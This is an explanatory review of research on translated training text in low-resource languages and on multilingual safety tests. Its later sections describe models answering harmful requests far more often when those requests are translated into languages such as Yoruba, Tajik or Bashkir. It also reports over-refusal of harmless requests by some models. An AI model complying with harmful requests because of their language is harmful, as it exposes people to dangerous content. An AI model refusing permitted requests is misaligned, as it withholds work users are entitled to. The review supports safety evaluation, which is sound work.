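Many languages have little ordinary web text. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web collection with 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A filter for machine translation would leave the Bible and might remove much of Wikipedia, while a filter for all translation could remove nearly everything.

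Strict filters also throw away good text. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) re-examined creole documents that the FineWeb2 filters had rejected, and the recovered documents nearly doubled the Mauritian and Haitian Creole collections. Those filters were not designed to detect machine translation, but a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of human text would cause the same kind of loss.

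It is not entirely clear whether filtering improves a model. The most direct comparison comes from an earlier generation of translation software. In *MT Detection in Web-Scraped Parallel Corpora*, Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis removed machine translations from collections of paired sentences. Their best translation system trained on the filtered data outperformed one trained on all of it. But a translation system learns to reproduce the translations in its training data, so bad ones may harm it more than they would harm a language model in pretraining.

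In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained separate language models on different types of English web text. The model trained only on text labelled as machine translated was among the worst, but a model trained on the full unfiltered mixture beat every model trained on a single type. Mixtures of the best types did better still, but they left out advertising and song lyrics as well as machine translation, so the gain can't be credited to removing translations.

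Text that people rate more highly may not train a better model. In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024), van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues had linguists rate four web collections in smaller European languages, then trained models on the collections for five of those languages. The linguists gave OSCAR one of the two highest ratings, but it produced the worst models. CC100, which the linguists rated somewhat lower, produced the best. The study concerned text quality in general. Its starting model had already been trained on CC100, which may have affected the comparison.

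Developers can also limit translated text without removing all of it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that translated instruction data made an earlier model worse. For the new model, the developers used about 1.5 billion of the 8.8 billion available tokens of translated Tamil. They also capped machine-translated Tamil in the Latin alphabet, which many people use online, at 0.8 billion of 6.9 billion tokens. Even with this cap, people had written only about 0.02 billion of the 1.35 billion tokens of Latin-alphabet Tamil in the training data (1.5%), so excluding all machine-produced text would have left the model with almost no examples of that way of writing.

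## What does translated training text do to a language model's quality?

Whether developers should filter out translated text depends on what they could use instead. A model trained on native text is usually somewhat better than one trained on the same amount of translated text. But developers working on small languages rarely have that much native text, and if they have only a little, adding translated text usually helps. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than today's chatbots, because researchers have to train each one from scratch.

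### Perplexity and minimal pairs

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

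Perplexity depends on subject matter as well as language. A model trained on recipes will have a lower perplexity on recipes than on court rulings, even if its grammar is perfect. Minimal pairs test grammar more directly. Each pair has two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The keys to the car are missing" and "The keys to the car is missing". The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

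### English models trained on translations from 24 languages

Kunz trained small English models, each with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on text translated into English from one of 24 languages, and trained others on native English web pages for comparison. The translations came from FineTranslations, a collection of web pages translated into English by Google's Gemma 3 27B model. All the models split text into tokens in the same way, so their perplexities are comparable. The table shows perplexity on native English web pages for the native models and for the models trained on translations from six of the 24 languages.

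| Training text | Perplexity, 100 MB | Perplexity, 1 GB | Grammar, 100 MB | Grammar, 1 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native English | 29.06 | 15.25 | 67.14% | 75.44% |
| From Swedish | 38.22 | 20.96 | 67.67% | 74.37% |
| From Swahili | 42.84 | 22.62 | 66.00% | 72.77% |
| From Tamil | 46.80 | 25.19 | 67.54% | 73.49% |
| From Javanese | 46.95 | 24.68 | 65.30% | 68.95% |
| From Ukrainian | 47.93 | 25.95 | 64.53% | 71.48% |
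| From Zulu | 40.87 | 25.67 (under 1 GB) | 66.96% | 70.46% (under 1 GB) |

The Zulu collection was too small to fill a gigabyte, so the larger Zulu model was trained on less text than the other larger models. At 100 MB, where the amounts are equal, the Zulu model is close to the Swedish one on both tests. The larger Zulu model's weaker results in the 1 GB columns may therefore be due more to the amount of text than to the language.

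At 1 GB, the native model gave the correct next token a probability about 37% higher, on average, than the model trained on translations from Swedish. But this test favours the native model, which was trained on text from the same web collection as the test pages. On text from Wikibooks, Wikivoyage and Wikinews, the translation-trained model's perplexity was only 9% to 21% higher than the native model's, so much of the gap on web pages could come from the pages' topics.

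The grammar gap is smaller. At 100 MB, some of the translated models scored slightly above the native one. At 1 GB they all scored below it, by about 1 point for Swedish and 6.5 for Javanese. (The paper's running text gives the native score as 76.01%, which would widen each gap by about half a point.)

In the same table, 19 languages had a full gigabyte of translations, and all 19 resulting models beat the native model trained on 100 MB in both perplexity and grammar. This comparison is more useful to someone with very little native text, since at this scale ten times as much translated text produced better models.

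The best predictor of a model's perplexity was how well Gemma translated from the source language of its training text, with better translation linked to lower perplexity (correlations of −0.80 to −0.86). Translation quality did not predict grammar scores, which were higher when the source language's sentence structure resembled that of English (a correlation of 0.61 at 1 GB). However, that correlation comes from 17 languages, and the rank correlation was only 0.32, so a few languages may account for most of it.

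Translation also reduced the variety of words. A 100 MB sample of native English contained about 836,000 different words, while the translated samples contained 351,000 to 611,000.

Kunz points out that these results are close to a best case for translated text, because current models translate into English better than into small languages. Kunz chose English because it has good tests. A Zulu model would have to learn from translations into Zulu, which are likely to contain more mistakes and more traces of English. The subject matter would also differ, since a page translated from Swahili into English keeps the Swahili author's choice of subject, while a Swahili model trained on translated English pages would learn mainly about things that interest English speakers. It is less clear whether larger models trained on more text would cope better with translationese or learn it more thoroughly.

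### Equal amounts of text in Hindi and Gujarati

Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, tested translation out of English, the direction that matters for most languages. They translated English web pages into Hindi and Gujarati, then trained models on either the translations or the same amount of native web text. The Hindi models had 85 million parameters and the Gujarati models 28 million. They also trained English models on text translated from Hindi. They then trained each model further on language-understanding tasks, such as classifying news articles and reviews.

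To filter the translations, Doshi and colleagues trained a very small model on native text and used it to calculate the perplexity of each translated document. A high perplexity means the document doesn't read like the native text, so they kept the documents with lower scores. They then trained some models on additional native text, equal to 10% of those models' earlier training data.

| Training text | Hindi tasks | Gujarati tasks | English tasks | English grammar judgement |
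| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native | 77.60 | 79.95 | 76.87 | 40.26 |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.26 | 77.65 | 71.84 | 31.10 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.63 | 79.55 | 74.60 | 34.03 |
| Translated, filtered, plus 10% native | 77.52 | 80.23 | 75.83 | 35.75 |

In Hindi and Gujarati, filtering and adding a little native text closed almost the whole gap. The comparison in the last row isn't quite equal, because those models trained on 10% more text than the models trained on native text. The "native" text also came from the web, partly from mC4, the collection in which Katz and colleagues found so much translated Yiddish. If some of the native Hindi was machine-translated, the true gap is larger than the table shows.

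The last column shows scores on one of the English tasks, in which the model judges whether sentences are acceptable English (0 is chance and 100 is perfect). The gap on this task stayed wide even after filtering and the extra native text. Translated text may be good enough for learning what a review is about, but less useful for learning which sentences a native speaker would reject.

The results also depended heavily on the source language. Among the 28-million-parameter English models, the one trained on native English text averaged 70.93. The model trained on filtered translations from Hindi averaged 68.58, and the one trained on filtered translations from Gujarati averaged only 60.47. Weaker translation from Gujarati may be the reason. Doshi and colleagues also suggest that Hindi web pages are easier to translate because they mix in more English. Many low-resource languages have worse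 translation software than Gujarati.

Training on translated text in one language did not seem to harm a model's performance in another. A model trained on native English and translated Hindi averaged about 76.3 on the English tasks, compared with 75.9 for a model trained on native text in both languages.

### Adding translated text when native text is scarce

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested whether training on translations first helps when native text is limited. They trained models of 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on text translated from English into Indonesian or Tamil, then continued with 1 billion tokens of native Indonesian or 2.5 billion tokens of native Tamil. The table gives results for the largest models, in percent. "No pretraining" means that the model learned only from the task's examples.

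| Pretraining text | Indonesian grammar | Tamil grammar | Indonesian sentiment | Tamil sentiment | Indonesian toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 56.0 | 75.8 | 41.0 |
| Native only (4.3 billion tokens in Indonesian, 5 billion in Tamil) | 57.4 | 70.9 | 63.7 | 86.2 | 54.7 |
| Translated only | 49.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 45.2 |
| Translated, then limited native | 54.5 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 92.1 | 48.3 |

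Starting with translations helped. Models that trained on translations and then on limited native text predicted new native text better than models that had only the same limited native text. In Tamil, they even beat models trained on twice as much native text. This is striking because the Tamil translations were poor. The translation system scored 4.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. (BLEU is harsh on languages that build long words, as Tamil does.)

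Training on translations alone worked less well. On Indonesian grammar, the largest model trained this way did no better than chance. However, larger translation-only models generally predicted native text better than smaller ones, so they were learning more than the quirks of the translation software.

Velasco and Roque also tried having a language model simplify the English before translation, since simple sentences are easier to translate. Models trained on the translations were worse at predicting native text, apparently because the loss of variety outweighed any gain in translation accuracy.

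The clearest failure was in toxicity detection, where models had to sort Indonesian text into hateful, rough or clean. This skill may overlap with recognising a harmful request. Models pretrained on native text scored highest at every size. Models pretrained only on translated text beat models with no pretraining by just 1 to 4 points, and further training on native text closed only part of the gap.

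Velasco and Roque think toxicity depends on cultural nuance, which translated text does not teach. This is plausible because a literal translation of an English insult may not be an insult in Indonesian. But half of the English source text came from educational pages, which probably contain few insults. The native models had also seen over four times as much native Indonesian as the models with mixed training, and the comparison includes no model trained on only the smaller native amount. The result therefore shows that translated text was a poor substitute for native text on this task, but not that adding translations made the models worse at it.

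Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*. They translated about 100 billion tokens of English web text into nine languages, one sentence at a time, using only text that software had rated as educational. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the English and the translations together. In Swahili it averaged 44.4% on a set of reasoning and comprehension tests, ahead of a Swahili-specific model (40.6%) and Gemma (40.2%), which had twice as many parameters. In Welsh it scored 38.7%, ahead of a larger model made for Welsh (37.1%). In French and Spanish it trailed Gemma by about 4 points.

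This pattern suggests that translated text helps most where the competing models had little text to learn from. But Wang and colleagues compared their model with other developers' models, which used different data and methods, rather than with a model trained on the same amount of native Swahili. The latter comparison would have been impossible, because they had over 100 billion tokens of translated Swahili, while the web collection that Kunz describes has only 570 million words of native and translated Swahili combined. Most of the tests were also first written in English, and some are school science questions, which should suit a model trained on translated English educational pages.

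In all of these studies, researchers chose the source text and translated it, and in some they also filtered the output. A web crawl contains whatever site owners decided to translate. Good results with translated educational pages therefore don't show that the translated text already on the web is equally useful. Some of it may help with particular skills, though. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that models translate worse when developers remove bilingual web documents from the training data, and that restoring the translated passages recovers much of the lost ability.

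### Translated instructions

Developers also translate the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. In principle, this could do less harm than translated pretraining text, because instruction training mostly teaches a model what form an answer should take. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tested this in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They took native examples from Aya, a collection that volunteers wrote in their own languages. They also took equal numbers of English examples from Aya and translated them with Google Translate or Cohere's language model Command R. They then trained eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

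The difference between training on native and translated instructions depended on the test. In XQuAD, the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. The largest model, Qwen1.5-14B, gave exactly the right answer 36.5% of the time after native training, and 28.5% or 26.4% after training on translations. School mathematics and a translated multiple-choice exam showed no consistent gap. On open-ended questions, native training had a large advantage when the questions were translated and GPT-4-Turbo graded the answers. It had little or no advantage when the questions were native or when Command R+, another Cohere model, was the grader. A developer who tested only with translated exams could easily conclude that translated instructions are just as good.

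Unlike native examples, examples translated from English contain translationese and cover things English speakers ask about. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues translated native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back. This kept the local subject matter but added two rounds of translation errors. Models trained on these round-trip examples beat models trained on examples translated from English in all ten comparisons on a Chinese knowledge test, and in six of ten on a Russian reading test. So the missing local content may matter more than the awkward wording, at least for tests of knowledge.

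That experiment used well-resourced languages with good translation software, and models from 2023 and early 2024. Translation errors are probably a bigger problem in a language such as Wolof. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes how developers compared several translation systems, chose Google Translate and had native speakers rate the results for meaning and for the quality of the Wolof. The developers combined the translated instructions with native and bilingual material, and say they do not regard translations as a replacement for native text.

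Developers can also rewrite translated prompts, for instance to make them more natural or more difficult. *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports that this gives much better results than using plain translations, even without any native examples.

### Translationese in what models write

Models trained on unnatural text might be expected to write unnaturally. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, tested whether models prefer machine-translated or more idiomatic Swedish. They collected 600 lines from English film and television subtitles, each with a machine translation and a more idiomatic version by a native speaker. For example, the machine translated "Poor little thing" as *Stackars lilla sak*, which could sound rude because *sak* refers to objects. A Swede would say *Din stackare*.

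Sixteen versions of fairly small models chose the human phrasing 46–58% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When the prompt included the English line and asked for a translation, this fell to 32–49%, so seeing the English seems to make models favour literal wording. The poor performance is more surprising because the annotator deliberately picked lines that the software had translated awkwardly.

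Training on native text seems to help. Llama 3 8B chose the human phrasing 48% of the time, and 57% after further training on Scandinavian text. On an earlier set of Swedish pairs, where annotators had agreed that the idiomatic sentence was clearly better, the Scandinavian-trained model chose that sentence 81% of the time before instruction training and 59% after. Kunz's *Dialects* paper links such drops to translated instruction data. But Kunz and colleagues found that instruction training lowered the score for some models and raised it for others, and they did not compare native with translated instructions.

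In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate native text from human translations, then applied them to text that models had written directly in several languages. The German classifier labelled 60% of passages by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 38% of those by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 57% and 35%.

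A native German speaker who looked at a handful of Gemini's sentences labelled none of them as translated. The models used few of the rare words that mark a text as translated, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), but they used common words such as *auch* ("also") about as often as translators do.

Valentini and colleagues found less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, although one might expect more in smaller languages. They suggest that the models may have been trained on less translated text in Greek and Pashto, which is hard to reconcile with what Thompson and colleagues found on the web. Other possible reasons are that Greek and Pashto have freer word order, or that English patterns interfere more with languages closer to English. The Pashto result is less reliable because its "native" examples came from Wikipedia, some of which may be translated, and the classifier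 was 87.5% accurate, compared with over 99% for the other languages.

The study didn't test why the German and Spanish output resembled translation. One possible cause is translated training text. Another is that models process other languages partly through English-like internal states, which could produce translationese even if none of the training text were translated.

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that training examples cause at least some of the awkward wording, though only for models that are translating. Expert translators reviewed documents that models had translated from English into Chinese and from German into English. In roughly half of them, they marked more than 20% of the text as unnatural. By the same standard, they judged 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English examples used to train translation models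 to be unnatural. When Li and colleagues improved those examples or removed the worst ones before training, the models translated more naturally.

### The claimed feedback loop

Some people fear a feedback loop in small Wikipedia editions, in which each model learns from earlier models' poor translations and translates even worse. There is evidence for several steps in this loop. Thompson and colleagues found a lot of poor translation on the web, and developers train on web text. Kunz, as well as Doshi and colleagues, found that training on translated text produces a worse model than training on the same amount of native text. Li and colleagues showed that unnatural translations in training data lead to unnatural output.

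Errors need not grow without limit when translation systems train on earlier systems' output. Suppose a system trained only on native text makes 4 errors per 100 sentences (the numbers are made up), and people publish its output until half of the available text is machine translated. If the next system makes the same 4 errors and also copies the errors in its training text, it makes 4 + ½ × 4 = 6. With the same mix of text, the one after that makes 4 + ½ × 6 = 7, then 7.5, and the total never exceeds 8, twice the original rate. If all the training text were machine translated, the errors would instead grow by 4 with every generation. The outcome depends on how much native text remains, how faithfully models copy errors and how much translation methods improve.

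So far, model improvements seem to outweigh any harm from translated training text in many languages. Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models by having them translate English text into 29 languages and back. Quality was much lower in languages with a small share of Common Crawl, but the gap has narrowed with successive model releases. There could still be a feedback loop, since translation might have improved faster without one. The result is also an average over 29 languages that all have an official written standard. Greenlandic is not among them, and a language with little text outside a badly translated Wikipedia would be more exposed to such a loop.

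Developers could weaken the loop by removing bad translations before training, but models may not be good at spotting them. Burkert and colleagues also asked models to find grammatical errors in sentences that linguists wrote and selected to be difficult. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models more often accepted a wrong sentence than rejected a correct one. A filter with the same tendency would let many errors into the next model's training text.

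## Do models refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages?

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered under 1% of harmful test requests in English. It answered 16% to 53% of them in each of four low-resource languages, and 79% in at least one of the four. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Deng and colleagues (2024) found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards.

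Many newer models still refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages. The gap ranges from zero to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model, the language and the test. Some models comply with harmful requests more often in English.

### How a refusal test works

Researchers give a model the same harmful and harmless requests in several languages, and a grader labels each answer. The grader may be a person, a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model, called a judge. For each language, researchers then report how often the model answers harmful requests (harmful compliance) and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal).

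*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) shows why tests need both safe and unsafe requests. It includes 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests from XSTest, a public test set, in English and 11 other languages. Google's Gemma 3 12B graded each answer using the English original of the request. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Another model refused unsafe requests about equally often in every language, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others. Testing only unsafe requests would have missed this difference.

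A model can also have a low harmful-compliance rate because it doesn't understand the requests. *MSTS* (2025), a safety test that combines pictures with text, uses a separate label for answers that are "safe by accident". For MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, 5.0% of answers in English were safe by accident, compared with 47.8% in other languages. The share of unsafe answers was also higher in other languages, at 7.5% compared with 3.0% in English. If the model learned those languages better without further safety training, some of its accidentally safe answers might become unsafe.

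Graders score incoherent answers differently. Some count anything that isn't a refusal as compliance, including gibberish, while others count only answers with harmful content. Comparing compliance rates from different studies is therefore risky, even for the same language.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how well models refuse harmful requests with how well they answer harmless ones. A single score is convenient for choosing a model, but separate scores are more useful for comparing languages, because a model can be too permissive in one language and too cautious in another.

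### Ten models in 79 languages

The test with the most languages is *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), which covers ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each model, Migone took the requests it had answered safely in English and measured the share that got an unsafe answer after translation. Averaged across languages, this share was 21.9% for the best model and 44.4% for the worst.

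Selecting requests this way excludes those that the model answers unsafely even in English. Some of those may get a safe answer in translation, so the count includes only changes for the worse. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to a random 25% of requests in every language. About 25% of the requests it answered safely in English would get an unsafe answer in Khmer, even though the model is equally safe in both languages. The 21.9% and 44.4% are therefore not differences in the rate of unsafe answers between English and other languages.

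Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) gives those differences for what appears to be the same test. The share of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in one group of models, by about 15 in a second and by 6 to 9 in a third. In the remaining group it rose by less than 6 points, but only because those models also gave many unsafe answers in English.

Welo Data sells multilingual testing to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps. It is also connected to the research, as Welo Data (2026) announced in a press release that Migone would speak about the findings at a conference. The study's design, as the company describes it, is reasonable. The requests came from existing datasets and covered 14 kinds of harm. Some were harmful, some only controversial and some safe. Commercial software translated them, people reviewed a sample, and an automatic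 grader scored more than 210,000 answers, or roughly 270 for each model in each language.

Migone's later paper is more cautious than the company's account. Broadly the same language families are riskiest for all ten models, but the translations in those families also tend to be garbled. Every model received the same translations, so bad ones could explain the shared pattern. Differences in how the models respond to particular families are harder to explain this way, and they remained after every control Migone applied.

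The second caveat is that the test doesn't support ranking the models by how well their English safety carries over to other languages. Migone calculated the rates from the same answers in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. The test still supports the claim that English safety doesn't reliably carry over.

### Eight open models in up to 60 languages

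Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight models that anyone can download. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, in 60 languages, and another 500 from WildGuardMix in 44 languages. They also made a harmless version of each request by replacing the harmful part and keeping the sentence structure.

The table gives the results in percent. "Translated" is the average harmful-compliance rate across the translated versions.

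| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, over-refusal | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
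| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 29.6 |

Olmo is the clearest example of a gap that English-only tests miss. It refused every original HarmBench request in English but complied with 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama complied most often in English on both sets of requests. Gemma complied less often in translation on one set and more often on the other, so whether a model is safer in English can depend on the requests tested.

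GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost never complied with harmful requests in any language, but refused about a third to a half of harmless ones. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did much better on HarmBench, where it rarely complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. On WildGuardMix, however, it refused 17.0% of harmless requests.

The over-refusal figures are probably too high for all eight models. When native or fluent speakers with safety expertise checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some requests labelled harmless still looked harmful to them, so a model may have had good reason to refuse those.

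The comparison with English is also imperfect, because the English columns use the original requests, while the translated versions also have some of their wording changed. On WildGuardMix, paraphrasing alone raised harmful compliance by up to 3.7 percentage points. That is less than the rise of 11 points for Apertus 70B or 7.9 for Olmo on the same set, so differences in wording probably don't account for all of those gaps.

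Neuwinger and colleagues used a judge made by OpenAI, which could in principle favour OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When they regraded 5,000 answers with two judges from another model family, the direction of their main results didn't change. They also tested versions of the requests that mentioned local groups, institutions or events, and most models complied with these less often than with plain translations. Tests that translate English requests therefore don't always understate the risk.

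### Tests of particular languages

Averages over dozens of languages can hide extreme cases. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested one open model, Qwen2.5 14B, in English and four other languages. The table adds each language's resource class on the scale from Joshi and colleagues, which runs from 0 (fewest resources) to 5 (most).

| Language | Harmful compliance | Resource class | Family | Script |
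| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.9% | 5 | Indo-European | Latin |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 3 | Indo-European | Cyrillic |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 2 | Niger-Congo | Latin |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 1 | Turkic | Cyrillic |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 1 | Indo-European | Cyrillic |

These are among the largest gaps in any recent test. The grader counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so in Tajik the model may have given confused answers more often than ones that would help someone do harm. Ivanova, who is fluent in Russian and has a background in Turkish and Farsi, reviewed the machine translations into the related languages Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. This check could catch obvious failures but might miss subtler ones.

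Four studies have tested models in Yoruba, and comparing them shows how much the results depend on the model and the test. The table gives the change in harmful compliance from English to Yoruba, in percentage points. A plus sign means the model complied more often in Yoruba.

| Study | Change from English to Yoruba |
| --- | --- |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5 14B: +57 |
| Faruna (2026), in *LSR* | Gemini 2.5 Flash: about +35 |
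| Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Llama 3.1 8B: +9 |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) | GPT-4o Mini: +23; Gemini 2.0 Flash: −7; Qwen3 32B: −12; Llama 3.1 8B: −23; Aya 101: −35 |

Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with roughly two million speakers. Each language had only 14 requests, so a single answer changes the rate by 7 points, and the gap between Yoruba and Igala is about three answers.

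The grading is a bigger problem, because Faruna's program looked for English refusal phrases and also counted answers of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals. If Gemini wrote a long, polite refusal in Hausa, the program would have recorded it as compliance. Faruna wrote the West African requests directly in each language, which avoids translation errors, but the English requests were blunter and lacked the same cultural framing. Some of the drop could therefore come from the framing or the grader. The results justify a larger test in these languages, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the gap's size.

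Gaikwad ran a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, using software to translate 75 HarmBench requests into five languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the 375 attempts in other languages:

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |

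A statistical test put the probability of such a lopsided result at 0.0013 if the true rates were equal. The test treats the 375 answers as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests in five languages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The 25 requests with additional background text produced 24 of the 35 unsafe answers, and the 50 direct requests produced the other 11.

A small language model graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Gaikwad therefore presents the test as evidence that a gap exists, not as a measure of its size. Gaikwad also suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain why the rates are well below the 79% for GPT-4. That comparison is weak because the 79% figure includes requests that succeeded in any one of four languages, and the two tests used different models and requests.

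Llama 3.1 8B gave more unsafe answers in Yoruba than in English in Gaikwad's test, but its unsafe-answer rate was 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English in the *Red-Teaming* study. The English rates explain part of this disagreement. In Gaikwad's test the English rate was zero, so the Yoruba rate could not be lower. In the *Red-Teaming* study the English rate must have been at least 23%.

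The *Red-Teaming* study also measured how well the models understood Yoruba. Aya 101, a model from Cohere's research group that covers 101 languages, scored only 0.28, and the study attributes its apparent safety to poor comprehension. It gives the same explanation for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, which complied more often in Nigerian Pidgin than in English, by 12 and 15 points. Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English, so a model can probably understand a Pidgin request even if it has seen little Pidgin text.

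This suggests that compliance with harmful requests may rise once a model understands them in a language, then fall if it also learns to refuse them in that language. Two models at different stages could therefore show opposite gaps in the same language.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

The strongest models in *AIR-BENCH Live*, a benchmark from July 2026, showed no gap. The benchmark compares 14 models' safety scores on 670 English requests with their scores on 2,680 requests in four languages, including English. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets. Both companies have since released newer models. Most of the other models tested did slightly worse on the multilingual set, with an average drop of 0.03.

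The four-language score includes the English requests, so comparing it with the English score understates any gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so its score in the other three languages must have averaged about 0.49, a drop of about 0.16 rather than 0.12. The same calculation gives a drop of about 0.11 for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect overall scores, so their scores did not drop outside English, but the safety score does not measure whether they refused more harmless requests in those languages.

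Three languages besides English are too few to show how these models behave in Khmer, Yoruba or Tajik. The best recent evidence on a wider range of languages comes from open models. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, which covered up to 60 languages, Qwen3.5 27B complied with at most 0.4% of the translated requests. So at least one current model refuses harmful requests about as reliably in many languages as in English. Olmo 3.1 and the first Apertus models are also recent, but their refusals are less consistent across languages.

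These results look hard to reconcile with Migone's, in which even the best model gave unsafe translated answers to about a fifth of the requests it had handled safely in English. The age of Migone's models may be part of the reason. If Welo Data's December 2025 account describes the same test, they are at least a year old. The requests also differ, since Welo Data's categories include medical advice and misinformation, where it is less obvious what counts as a safe answer than for a plainly criminal request.

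Some developers test their own models in many languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety test of 9,330 questions across 50 languages, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to compare its models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. DeepSeek asked the full set of questions in widely used languages but only a sample in rarer ones, so the results are less precise for the rarer languages, where problems seem most likely.

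DeepSeek's scoring also makes the results hard to compare with refusal rates. A safe, helpful answer earned 5 points, a refusal 4 and an unsafe answer 0. A model that refused everything would therefore score 80%. DeepSeek labels a language "high-risk" if a model scores below 60%, which can happen only if more than a quarter of its answers are unsafe. A model could give unsafe answers 20% of the time in some language, many times its rate in English, and the language would not be labelled high-risk.

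For other languages, researchers are still building the tests. In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) present what they believe is the first safety test set made for Albanian, with 2,951 requests written directly in the language. They describe how to run the test but do not report results for any model. The set leaves out regional dialects and slang, covering only standard Albanian. All 11 of its categories are kinds of harm, so measuring over-refusal would require a separate set of harmless requests.

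African languages have fewer tests than the languages of other multilingual regions, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies. *AfriGuard* (2026) is one attempt to add more, with speakers checking whether each machine-translated request keeps its meaning. Even Migone's 79 languages are about 1% of the world's roughly 7,000. Models can barely write many of the others, which limits the harm they could do in those languages for now, but that protection will weaken as models learn more languages.

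### Is the gap systematic?

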